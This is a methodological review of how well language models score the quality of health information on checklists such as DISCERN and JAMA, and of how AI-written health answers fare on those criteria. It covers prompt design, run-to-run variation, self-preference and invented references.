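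Without the handbook's guidance in its prompt, an LLM could reasonably give the Northfield leaflet a 5 for sources, because the leaflet cites a trial and lists it at the end. A fuller prompt that includes the guidance should lower the score to 3, because the leaflet's other statements have no references.

Researchers can also ask about one item at a time. When an LLM answers all the items in one response, each answer is based partly on the earlier ones, so a row of 4s may make another 4 more likely. Separate requests prevent this, but each text then takes 16 requests instead of one, and some DISCERN questions depend on others. The rater should skip Question 2 if Question 1 gets a 1, and Question 16 sums up the other answers, so the software has to include the earlier scores in later requests.

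A model's score for one text can also influence its scores for later texts. In *Evaluating the Quality of Health Information*, Arcot, Pondicherry and Chakraborty (2025) submitted 69 video transcripts to each of two chatbots in one continuous session. When a chatbot scored the last transcript, its context may still have included many of the earlier transcripts and the scores it had given them.

The prompt can ask the model for a bare score, an explanation or a quotation from the text. A quotation is probably the most useful, because a person can find it in the text and check whether it supports the score. Explanations are harder to check this way. *Assessing the accuracy and reasoning of using ChatGPT to evaluate the quality*, an early test on stories from HealthNewsReview.org, reports that ChatGPT's explanations averaged 2.90 out of 3 for consistency and 2.73 for relevance. Its ratings were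 still poor on several criteria, so a clear explanation is weak evidence that the score is right.

Asking a language model to reason before it scores a text may not help much. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-source LLMs rate AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 invented diabetes patients. Telling the models to reason in a structured way before scoring changed their average scores by at most 2.7 points out of 100.

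### Four prompts compared

Blackman and colleagues (2026) tested guidance and separate questions together. They used four prompts:

| | No guidance | With DISCERN guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist | Naïve | Augmented |
| One question at a time | Split | Combined |

Researchers searched for studies published since 2019 that gave a web page's exact address and its human DISCERN score, and they retrieved archived copies of 42 of these pages. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3) then scored the pages.

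Agreement with the human scores was weak to moderate. The combined prompt improved it modestly, and most for o3. Throughout, o3 did better than the other two models, including the newer GPT-5.2.

All three models gave poor pages too many points and good pages too few, a pattern called score compression. Blackman and colleagues think this should be expected when predicting a noisy, subjective score. A rater who is unsure about a page will make smaller errors on average by guessing near the middle of the scale.

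Some of this pattern would appear even if the second rater were a person. A very high human score is partly luck, since the raters may have been generous. Suppose again that the true totals have a standard deviation of 12 points and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 5. If one rater puts a page 20 points above the average, an equally good second rater would, on average, put it only about 17 points above. To show that LLMs compress scores more than people do, researchers would need a second human team to rate the same pages.

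The human scores also came from different studies. If one team scored more strictly than another, no rater could match both, and the models would not be the only cause of the weak agreement.

Golan and colleagues grouped pages by publisher instead of by score, so their results avoid the problem of lucky scores. The human reviewers gave pages from academic institutions and news outlets an average of 1.17 points more per question than pages from private clinics. ChatGPT's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.45. It scored the academic and news pages only 0.12 lower than the reviewers did, but the clinics' pages 0.60 higher. There were only nine pages, but overrating clinics' pages is the kind of error that would matter most to a patient choosing a clinic.

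In the diabetes study, ChatGPT's scores were too high, averaging 58.5 compared with 42.6 for the human raters. This difference moved the typical website from "fair" to "good" in the bands that Srinivasan and colleagues use. The spread of scores was almost the same, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points for ChatGPT and 11.3 for the human raters.

Subtracting 16 points from every ChatGPT score would correct the average but not the ranking of the websites. The rank correlation between ChatGPT and the human average was only 0.20, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 between the three human raters. With a correlation of 0.20, a website that people scored 10 points above their average would typically score only about 2 points above ChatGPT's average. The very short prompt may have caused the disagreement, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not try a longer one.

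More detailed guidance can spread out the scores. When Baek and colleagues gave the LLMs no list of what each recommendation should contain, the average score on each of seven questions fell between 74 and 78 out of 100. With a list written for each patient, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The gap between recommendations written with and without reference documents also grew from 10–17 points to 20–72 points.

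However, the scoring method also changed. With the list, the raters gave each element 0, 1 or 2 points, and without it they chose a number from 0 to 100. Baek and colleagues also had no clinicians' scores for comparison. Their results show that a detailed list helps LLMs tell the recommendations apart, but not that the scores are correct.

### Repeated runs

An LLM can give the same page a different score each time. When Blackman and colleagues had an LLM score nine pages ten times each, the gap between a page's highest and lowest total averaged 17.5 points and reached 43.

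A typical DISCERN quality band is 12 points wide, so a gap of 17.5 always puts the highest and lowest runs in different bands. A gap of 43 spans at least four of the five bands. The same page could score 30 ("poor") in one run and 73 ("excellent") in another.

The average gap of 17.5 points between the highest and lowest of ten runs overstates how much two runs typically differ, because the gap between the extremes grows with the number of runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.7, and two runs would differ by about 6.4 points on average. Günzerodt and colleagues' two human raters differed by 5.3 points on an adapted DISCERN, but that was a difference between two people, not between repeated runs of the same model. The 43-point gap is also far larger than the 18-point maximum difference between two reviewers of pages on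 trigeminal neuralgia.

Golan and colleagues found that ChatGPT often changed its score when they repeated a question. They still reported strong reliability because the averages of the three runs did not differ significantly (p = 0.94). This test does not measure whether the runs agreed on individual pages. If one page scored 3 and then 5, and another scored 5 and then 3, both runs would average 4.

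In this invented example, an LLM scores two pages too close together, and its scores also vary from run to run. Averaging several runs is a natural way to reduce that variation.

| | Human score | Five LLM scores | LLM average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor page | 30 | 38, 50, 44, 41, 47 | 44 | +14 |
| Good page | 70 | 63, 49, 56, 60, 52 | 56 | −14 |

In a single run, the LLM could score the poor page above the good one, by 50 to 49. Averaging several runs makes that much less likely, but the poor page still scores about 44, which is 14 points too high, and the good page about 56, which is 14 points too low. A hundred runs would only estimate those typical scores more precisely.

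A researcher needs human scores for some pages to remove the compression. In this example, the LLM's averages are 12 points apart and the human scores are 40 apart, so multiplying each average's distance from 50 by 40/12 restores the human scores of 30 and 70. This also multiplies the random variation by more than three, so it works well only after averaging.

In this example, averaging at least makes the order of the pages more reliable, but Blackman and colleagues found no improvement in agreement. The models' ratings of some pages may have been wrong in the same way every time, for instance too high for a well-written page without sources. But if the comparison used only the nine repeated pages, it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

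Researchers can also reduce the variation directly by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM chooses its words. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used this setting in *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models*, where they had GPT-4o judge 352 Italian news articles. They asked each question three times and got the same answer each time. But GPT-4o's answers usually matched the human experts' poorly. On sensational language, for example, its kappa with them was only 0.17.

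The amount of variation also depends on the model. In three runs at a temperature of 0.7, Baek and colleagues found that Gemma-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs, with or without the list for each patient. Nemotron's rose from 5.7 points without the list to 12.6 with it. A list that separates good answers from bad ones can therefore make an individual score less repeatable.

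### Ratings of medical videos

*Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* covers more models than any of the other studies, with twenty LLMs using DISCERN to rate videos that experts had already rated. Agreement with the experts ranged from −1.10 to 0.82 on Brennan–Prediger kappa. All twenty models scored the videos higher than the experts did, and adding scoring guidelines to the prompt improved their performance.

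Brennan–Prediger kappa can fall below −1, but only when it is weighted. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it assumes that every score is equally likely. On a five-point scale, two raters would then match by chance one time in five. If they never matched, the unweighted kappa would be (0 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or −0.25.

A weighted version can, because it gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the credit for a gap of g points is 1 − g²/16. If all scores are equally likely, the average credit is 0.75, which gives

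kappa = (average credit − 0.75) ÷ 0.25

The table shows the result if the LLM and the experts always differ by the same number of points.

| Gap between the scores | Credit | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 |

If the researchers used these weights, the worst result, a kappa of −1.10, means the model's ratings were typically almost three points away from the experts' ratings. With linear weights, the lowest possible kappa is −1.5, and −1.10 would mean an average gap of about 3.4 points. Either gap is a very large error on a scale from 1 to 5.

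The best result, 0.82, is also less impressive than it seems, because with quadratic weights a model could reach it by giving one point too many on 72% of its ratings and being right on the rest. Over 15 questions, that model would add about 11 points to the average total, nearly a full quality band. Agreement on individual questions tended to be lower than the overall figures, and on some questions the models and the experts disagreed significantly.

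However, LLMs do not always give higher scores than people. Arcot and colleagues tested LLMs on TikTok videos about irritable bowel syndrome that two physicians had rated with DISCERN. The median score per question was 1.8 from the physicians, 1.5 from ChatGPT and 2.2 from Microsoft Copilot. Gemini was also tested but could not calculate a score.

Across all 69 videos, the correlation with the physicians' scores was 0.60 for ChatGPT and 0.65 for Copilot. The physicians' correlation with each other was 0.96. The result also depended on who had made the video:

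| Video made by | Videos | ChatGPT's correlation | Copilot's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without a medical background | 43 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Someone with a medical background | 26 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Arcot and colleagues suggest that LLMs may misread technical language, and point out that the physicians watched the videos while the chatbots had only transcripts. A doctor's video may show a diagram, a list of side effects or the speaker's qualifications. The physicians scored the medical videos much higher than ChatGPT did (a median of 2.6, compared with 1.75), which would make sense if they gave credit for these visual details. Charnock tells raters to ignore an author's reputation, so some of that credit may have been undeserved.

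Copilot's scores for the medical videos varied little. The middle half of them spanned 0.25 points, compared with 1.10 for the physicians' scores. When a rater gives nearly every video the same score, its ranking of the videos can't agree closely with anyone else's.

### Which criteria models rate well and badly

Golan and colleagues published the results for each DISCERN question. The table covers the six questions where ChatGPT's average score differed significantly from the reviewers', plus the question on sources. The standard deviations, calculated from the published standard errors, show how widely the scores varied.

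| Question | Reviewers' average | ChatGPT's average | Reviewers' SD | ChatGPT's SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Sources | 3.04 | 2.85 | 1.67 | 0.66 |
| 5. Dates | 2.74 | 3.52 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 9. How treatment works | 3.67 | 4.41 | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| 10. Benefits | 3.59 | 4.15 | 1.05 | 0.46 |
| 11. Risks | 2.33 | 3.67 | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| 12. Outcome without treatment | 2.41 | 3.19 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 15. Shared decisions | 3.59 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 0.86 |

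The largest difference was on the question about risks. A low score on this question usually means that a page leaves out a treatment's risks, and ChatGPT often gave such pages a middling or good score. Patients would need a rater's help most on this question, because they are unlikely to notice a missing warning.

ChatGPT's average score for sources was close to the reviewers', but it may have hardly distinguished pages with good references from pages with none. Its scores mostly stayed near 3, whereas the reviewers must have given many 1s and 5s, since their standard deviation was 1.67.

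In the early ChatGPT study of health news, ChatGPT performed best on costs, with an F1 of 0.82, and scored below 0.5 on benefits, conflicts of interest and the quality of the evidence. According to the study, it did worse than trained classifiers, which also did well on costs, a topic with a distinctive vocabulary. Judging the evidence behind a story takes more than recognising words, and a conflict of interest may not be visible in the text.

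Pratelli and colleagues tested criteria from two organisations that rate news publishers, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the experts on whether an article negatively targets a person or group (kappa 0.71). It agreed poorly on bias (0.21) and sensational language (0.17), which were rated on four levels. It found more of both than the experts did, but its ratings were usually only one level away from theirs.

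When the researchers merged the existing answers from four levels into two, kappa rose to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language because many of GPT-4o's near misses no longer counted as errors. A checklist with yes-or-no questions can therefore produce higher agreement than DISCERN even when the rater is no better.

These kappas are also somewhat inflated, because they cover only the articles on which the human experts agreed with each other. The study left out the criteria closest to the transparency items on a health checklist, which are author information, funding and ownership. Pratelli and colleagues considered author information simple enough to extract with fixed rules, while funding and ownership require information not normally in the article.

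Evidence from schools suggests that researchers can't count on automating the checklist items that people find easy and leaving the rest to people, because LLMs may find different items easy. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which LLMs scored pupils' short written answers. A task's difficulty for human experts had no detectable effect on how well the models did, and some of the tasks that people found easiest were among the hardest for the models. Health checklists may be different, but each item needs its own test against human scores.

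### Models rating their own output

An LLM that grades a leaflet it wrote may favour its own work. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues that found such self-preference and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own writing.

Srinivasan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate four leaflets on diabetes, one each from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It gave them 61.0 points on average, and the human raters gave them 43.9. This 17.1-point gap is close to the 15.9-point gap for ordinary websites, so there is little sign that ChatGPT favours AI-generated text in general. ChatGPT wrote only one of the leaflets, which is too few to test whether it favours its own text.

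The paper reports no significant difference between ChatGPT's and the human raters' scores for these leaflets (p = 0.13). But with only four leaflets, the test could not have given a p-value below 0.125, even if ChatGPT had scored every leaflet far higher than the human raters did. The result is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT rates AI-generated text accurately.

Baek and colleagues used a better design for this question because each of their four LLMs rated its own recommendations and those of the other three. They measured self-preference as the average score a model gave itself minus the average it gave the others. GLM-5 favoured itself with and without the list for each patient. Gemma-4 scored itself 0.89 points higher than the others without the list and 4.38 points lower with it. The other two models showed no clear preference under at least one of the methods.

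This measure mixes favouritism with real differences in quality. Suppose that Gemma-4 gives its own recommendations 60 points and the others 64, while the other raters give Gemma-4's recommendations 57 and the others 64. Gemma-4 rates its own recommendations four points below the others, but the other raters put them seven points below, so Gemma-4 favours its own by three points. With the list, Gemma-4's recommendations did score lower than Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions, so the lower scores it gives itself may simply reflect weaker recommendations.

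The choice of rater can affect scores more than self-preference does. Without the list, Gemma-4 scored the same recommendations about 13 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did. With the list, their scores were nearly equal on two of the seven questions, and Gemma-4 scored up to 7 points lower on the other five. If two studies use different LLMs as raters without such a list, a 13-point difference between their chatbots' scores may come entirely from the raters.

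## Which criteria fail when the author is an AI system

Human raters tend to give AI answers middling DISCERN scores. *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) combined 86 tests of chatbots from 42 studies published between 2022 and July 2025. In 49 of the tests (57%), the answers scored "good" or better (at least 51 out of 80 points).

Scores for newer models vary widely between studies. In Pu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-5 averaged 36 points on anaesthesia for children. Huang and colleagues report an average of 44 on depression during and after pregnancy, and *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* reports a median of 53.5 on knee pain.

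Four other studies tested models from the same family. *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covered macular degeneration, an eye disease. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues, 2026) covered intermittent fasting for people with chronic kidney disease. *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* covered prostate cancer, and *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* covered surgery.

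| Topic | Model | DISCERN score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia for children | ChatGPT-5 | 36 | Pu and colleagues |
| Macular degeneration | ChatGPT-5.1 | 41 | Lu and colleagues |
| Depression and pregnancy | ChatGPT-5 | 44 | Huang and colleagues |
| Surgery | ChatGPT-5.4 | 43–45 | *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* |
| Knee pain | GPT-5 | 53.5 (median) | Knee pain study |
| Prostate cancer | ChatGPT-5.2 | 60 | Prostate cancer study |
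| Fasting and kidney disease | ChatGPT-5 | 67 (sum of item averages) | Shah and colleagues |

Differences between model versions can't explain most of this variation, since scores for GPT-5 alone range from 36 to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 33 in the macular degeneration study, which is "poor" in the usual bands, and 66 in the kidney study, which is "excellent".

### Why the scores differ

Disagreement between raters is one likely cause. Whittaker and Sun found that raters in one study differed by up to 60 points on the same answers. None of the 42 studies reported training its raters. In the knee pain study, four surgeons scored the answers without first agreeing on how to apply the questions. The ICC for their averaged scores was 0.73 for GPT-5's answers but −0.30 for Grok 4's, so the surgeons disagreed about Grok's answers more than the scores differed from one answer to another. GPT-5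 scored significantly lower than the other three models when the researchers used the mean of the surgeons' scores, but not when they used the median.

Some raters are also more lenient than the handbook allows. The two kidney specialists in Shah and colleagues' study gave Claude 3.9 out of 5 for sources and 3.0 for dates, although, according to the paper, the answers lacked explicit citations. Both scores should be 1 under Charnock's rules. Correcting them would remove about five of the 33 points that separate Claude's two results.

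However, general leniency cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 scored about nine points higher on knee pain than on depression, while Grok 4 scored about five points lower.

Scores can also vary by topic within a single study. *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools* sorted 19 questions about remotely controlled surgery into four groups. ChatGPT-4o's average score ranged from 39 to 57 across the groups, while Gemini 2.5's ranged from 49 to 54.

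Prompts also differ between studies. Huang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues started a new chat for every question, while the knee pain researchers put a short patient history and all 17 questions into one prompt. Earlier questions may give a model useful context. Whittaker and Sun found that tests with more questions had higher scores where the researchers did not describe how they handled the chat history, and lower scores where they had probably cleared it. But the studies they compared also differed in other ways.

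It is often unclear whether a chatbot searched the web. Huang and colleagues did not switch search on, but they could not verify what the commercial systems did in the background. Lu and colleagues also left it off, yet found web links in some answers from ChatGPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. Search can raise a score by supplying sources. In the telesurgery study, Gemini gave sources in 16 of 19 answers and averaged 52.4, while ChatGPT-4o gave them in four and averaged 45.8. Removing the only reference from the Northfield leaflet lowered its score by ten points, so sources alone could account for this gap. Gemini's answers were also about 60% longer, which would leave more room for treatment information.

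Studies also differ in how they handle DISCERN questions that don't apply to a prompt. One of Lu and colleagues' prompts was "macular degeneration icd 10", a search for a diagnostic code, so a correct reply has no treatment to describe. If a rater gives it a 1 on each of DISCERN's seven treatment questions, it can't score more than 47 out of 75, however good it is. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* avoids this by applying DISCERN only to replies to the nine prompts about treatment.

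EQIP scores also depend on whether graders count items that cannot apply to plain text, such as illustrations and space for a patient's notes. Pu and colleagues left these items out, and ChatGPT's median was 58.8%, the score of an answer that earns 10 points on 17 items. Huang and colleagues' scoring has no "does not apply" option, so the same answer would have earned 10 points on 20 items, or 50%. ChatGPT's average in their study was 50.1%.

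None of these studies varied the possible causes one at a time, so their scores can't show which model family is better on health questions in general.

### Scores on individual criteria

Item scores show more clearly where AI answers lose marks. *Readability, Reliability, and Quality Analysis of Internet-Based Patient Education Materials* (Alamleh, Mavedatnia and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 web pages about Ménière's disease, an inner ear disorder, with answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The table shows its results beside those of the kidney study.

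| Criterion | Web pages (Ménière's) | ChatGPT (Ménière's) | Gemini (Ménière's) | ChatGPT-5 (kidney) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (kidney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Relevance | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Sources | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Dates | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Balance | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Further sources | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
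| Uncertainty | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Benefits | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Risks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Outcome without treatment | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

On Ménière's disease, the web pages had a higher average total than Gemini (38.5 compared with 35). Gemini scored higher on the treatment questions, with about 19 points out of 35 compared with 15.5, but lower on the reliability questions, mainly those on aims, sources, dates and balance.

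A low score is fair only if the lost marks reflect real faults in the text. A false fail occurs when a text has the quality a criterion stands for but does not meet the criterion. A false pass occurs when a text meets the criterion but lacks that quality.

### Aims and relevance

Readers can tell from a leaflet's opening paragraph whether the leaflet is for them. In a chat, the user's question serves that purpose, so the answer rarely needs to repeat it. Alamleh and colleagues' raters gave every chatbot session a 1 for aims and skipped the next question, as the handbook requires. An AI answer can therefore lose nine points for lacking something its reader does not miss, which makes the low mark a false fail. The mark would be justified if somebody copied the answer into an email without the question.

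High marks for relevance are mostly justified because chatbots usually stay on topic, but they can still misread the question. In Pu and colleagues' study, a parent's question was whether to stop breastfeeding before a child's anaesthetic. Perplexity's answer began with a prominent "no", apparently because the system took the question to be about weaning. The correct fasting times came further down, where a hurried parent might miss them. A rater who checks only whether the answer is on topic would wrongly pass it.

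### Sources

The references in an AI answer, unlike those in a leaflet, may not be sources used to write it. The answer may cite publications that do not exist or real ones that were not used, or it may have no references.

Without web search, models normally don't name sources unless the user asks for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) put questions to ten models without requesting references and found no formal citation in 3,030 answers. *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT* (Kilkenny, Whealan and colleagues, 2026) gave a JAMA score of 0 to ChatGPT's 25 answers about repairing a torn biceps tendon. That paper appeared in June 2026 but used answers collected in May 2024.

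A low mark for missing sources is a fair judgment of transparency, because readers cannot trace the claims, but it becomes a false fail if they take it to mean that the advice is wrong. In *Assessing the Quality, Readability, and Acceptability of AI-Generated Information* (Keating, Bollard and Potter, 2024), ChatGPT-4's answers about plastic surgery averaged a "poor" 34 on DISCERN, but twelve doctors from a plastic surgery unit rated the same answers 7.4 out of 10 for accuracy. Similarly, each of the five models in Pu and colleagues' study answered more than 90% of the questions accurately, but none had a "good" DISCERN score.

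Researchers can also cause low marks through how they prepare the answers. Pu and colleagues deleted the citation markers within each answer so that raters could not recognise the model, and kept only the reference list at the end. A reference list alone is not enough for full marks on DISCERN.

Invented references usually have plausible authors, the name of a real journal, and volume and page numbers, and DISCERN does not require the rater to look them up. An answer can therefore score 5 out of 5 for its sources even if they do not exist.

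Several studies have measured how often this happens. Naser also had the ten models supply references without web search and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used the ordinary ChatGPT interface and questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers intensive care for brain conditions, and *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covers cardiology.

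In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links given by AI systems with web search. They classed a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

| Setting | Model | Invented | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No web search | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | Naser |
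| No web search | DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | Naser |
| No web search | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | Naser |
| Orthopaedics, ordinary interface | ChatGPT-5 | 7.1% | Orthopaedics study |
| Intensive care for brain conditions | GPT | 27% | Intensive care study |
| Intensive care for brain conditions | Grok | 50% | Intensive care study |
| Cardiology, up to ten references | All tools tested | 0% | Cardiology study |
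| Cardiology, longer lists | ChatGPT-5 | 17% | Cardiology study |
| Web search, links only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | Rao and colleagues |
| Web search, links only | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 13.3% | Rao and colleagues |

Naser's rates of invented references are probably too high, although Naser calls them conservative. Naser counted a reference as invented if its best match in the databases scored below 80 out of 100. When Naser had another model check samples on the web, 71 of 75 references with scores of 65 to 79 turned out to be real, as did eight of 75 with lower scores.

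How often a model invents references depends partly on the request. All ten models Naser tested invented references 12 to 24 percentage points more often when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for classic papers. In the cardiology study, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references. Nine were on an emerging topic, and all ten came after the eleventh reference in a list. A patient who asks for a long list of the latest research on a new treatment is therefore at the greatest risk of getting false references.

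Web search does not reliably prevent invalid citations. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% to 95% of the references from 13 models were invalid, and online search had no consistent effect. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, which is designed for medicine, returned invented citations. Links on health questions are also less reliable than most. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of the healthcare links they tested from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 7.1% from GPT-5.1 and 5.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links to real pages that have since disappeared.

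A reference to a real paper may also have the wrong details. In the orthopaedics study, fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were correct on all seven points checked, including the authors, year and page numbers.

Software can remove most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of links that failed fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But a model using such a tool may replace a reference after writing the sentence, so the new link works but the sentence did not come from that page. The same can happen whenever a system writes first and looks for sources afterwards. Readers cannot tell from the finished answer which came first. A working link therefore shows only that a page exists, and a separate check is needed to establish whether the page supports the claim.

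### Dates

Readers use the date on a leaflet to judge how old its advice may be. A chatbot writes its answer on the day of the question, so a date on the answer would always look current, even if the model's training data ended two years earlier. The useful dates for an AI answer are those of its sources and of the latest information in its training data.

A text without dates should fail the date criterion if the rater wants to know how old the evidence is, but not if the rater only wants to know when the text was written. In the kidney study, ChatGPT-5 and Claude scored about 3 for dates, compared with about 4.5 for relevance. Shah and colleagues attribute the low date scores to the chatbots' inability to show how recent their information was.

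An AI system would earn the JAMA point for currency by printing today's date, even though that date doesn't show how current the information is. The same date would earn only a partial score on DISCERN's question about currency. Dated references can earn full marks on that question, but they are no help if the system invented them.

### Balance and further reading

Unbalanced leaflets are often written to sell something, and balance was one of the better signs of correctness in the iWISE study. AI answers usually have a calm tone and mention alternatives whether or not their facts are right, so their tone is a much weaker sign of accuracy. Grading an AI answer highly for tone alone can easily pass one that is wrong.

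The balance scores also depend on whether raters follow the handbook's rule against giving high marks to texts without sources. Alamleh and colleagues' raters gave both chatbots a 1, while the kidney specialists gave ChatGPT-5 a 4.5. The scores of 1 may be partly a second penalty for missing references.

The criterion on further reading is easier to judge. A chatbot can name the same patients' association that a leaflet might list, and if the organisation exists and deals with the illness, it deserves a high mark. A low mark matters less than it would for a leaflet because the user can ask for more sources in the next message, although the chatbot may then invent references.

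### Uncertainty

A leaflet author who writes that studies disagree has probably read some of them, but a model can produce the same sentence without having compared any. In one answer in Kilkenny and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote that pain after surgery "varies from person to person". That is true of almost any operation, but such a general caution can score a 5 under Charnock's rules.

Caveats are more informative if they appear where the evidence is weak and are absent where it is strong. Shah and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 acknowledged gaps in the evidence in 84% of its answers about fasting with kidney disease, and Claude in 88%. There is little research on this topic, so these caveats were mostly appropriate. But the study did not include a well-researched topic, so it can't show whether the models would have been more confident when the evidence was strong.

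AI answers do not always pass the uncertainty criterion. In the prostate cancer study, it was among the lower-scoring areas, along with sources, further support and the outcome without treatment. Human authors often do worse. In the Brazilian study of clear aligners, the 113 orthodontists' websites averaged only 1.2 for uncertainty.

### Benefits and risks

The criteria on benefits, risks and uncertainty are the best argument for continuing to use checklists on AI text. Patients deciding about an operation need to know what could go wrong, what it could achieve and how sure anyone is, whoever wrote the information. An answer that recommends surgery without mentioning any risks deserves a low mark.

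These criteria can also separate good answers from bad ones. On Ménière's disease, Gemini scored 3.0 for describing risks, while ChatGPT and the web pages each scored 2.0. Gemini also scored 4.0 for describing the outcome without treatment, compared with 1.5 for the web pages.

Passing a checklist criterion is no stronger evidence of quality for AI-generated text than it is for a leaflet. When Kilkenny and colleagues asked ChatGPT about risks, it listed infection, nerve damage, stiffness and another rupture of the tendon. That list is enough for a high mark, but the researchers note that the answers gave little detail on the risks of a general anaesthetic.

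An AI system's score can depend on whether researchers grade each answer separately or the whole conversation. They also asked ChatGPT how long the operation takes, and it answered one to two hours. Scored alone, this answer fails the criteria on risks and benefits. Both failures are misleading, because the user was not asking about either topic and could read about the risks in another answer. Scoring the whole conversation would avoid this problem, although some users will stop after the first reply.

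### Authorship and disclosure

When a leaflet names its author and funder, readers know who is answerable for it. In Pu and colleagues' study, all five models scored close to zero on the JAMA criteria for authorship, disclosure and currency, and earned almost all of their few points for attribution. Pu and colleagues argue that the benchmarks assume a fixed web page with a human author.

Failing an AI answer on authorship is justified in one respect, because no doctor or editor has taken responsibility for it. But nearly every AI answer fails this criterion, so it does not help in choosing between them.

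Lu and colleagues removed model names, logos and time stamps so that raters would not know which model wrote an answer. This may also have lowered the scores for authorship and currency, because raters did not see the product's name, which patients normally would, or the time of the reply, which patients might.

In Lu and colleagues' study, JAMA scores ranged from 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 2.0 for Grok 4. Qwen3-Max scored 1.9 but had the lowest Global Quality Score of the six models, 2.0 out of 5. Lu and colleagues interpret the JAMA score only as a measure of visible transparency, and it does not support a broader interpretation.

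### How the link with correctness can break

On human-written pages, disclosure can indicate correctness because careful publishers are more likely to provide it. With a chatbot, the same system writes both the correct and the incorrect answers, often in the same style. A request in the prompt can also change the style without making the system do any more checking. The models in Naser's study gave no references when they were not asked for any and tens of thousands when they were, although they had no web search in either case.

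Comparisons between models show little sign that higher-scoring answers are more accurate. In Pu and colleagues' study, Gemini answered all 33 questions accurately and averaged 37 on DISCERN. Perplexity had the highest DISCERN average, 43, but three of its answers contained hallucinations, a category that includes invented references and unsupported figures, and one was unsafe. The differences in accuracy between models were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that DISCERN favours worse answers.

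The number of references is also a poor guide to credibility. In Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but a larger share of GPT-5.1's links did not work (8.5% versus 4.2%).

References may still be associated with correctness in systems that search before they write. OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches to produce a long report, gave 41 links per question, and only 3.5% were invented. Most of its dead links had once worked, which suggests that it had retrieved real pages from an outdated index. References from such a system can still reflect some reading, but raters would need to know how the system works before giving credit for them.

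### Changes between runs

A chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, whereas a leaflet has the same text for every reader. A chatbot's score therefore describes only the answer that the rater saw. According to Whittaker and Sun, almost all the studies in their review asked each question only once.

Total scores can be fairly stable across repeated runs. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* repeated each of three questions five times, and all scores fell between 38.5 and 48. The paper attributes the moderate scores partly to missing references, a fault that would recur in every run.

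A chatbot can get similar total scores in two sessions but give different advice on a particular question. Shah and colleagues asked chatbots the same 25 questions twice, at least 24 hours apart. ChatGPT-5's accuracy score rose from 42 to 46 out of 50, and Claude's rose from 42 to 44. On whether fasting affects men and women with kidney disease differently, ChatGPT-5 scored 0 in the first session, meaning that the answer contained an error or left out something important, and 1 in the second. A patient who asked in the first session could therefore have received worse advice. Answers in the second session also tended to have more caveats.

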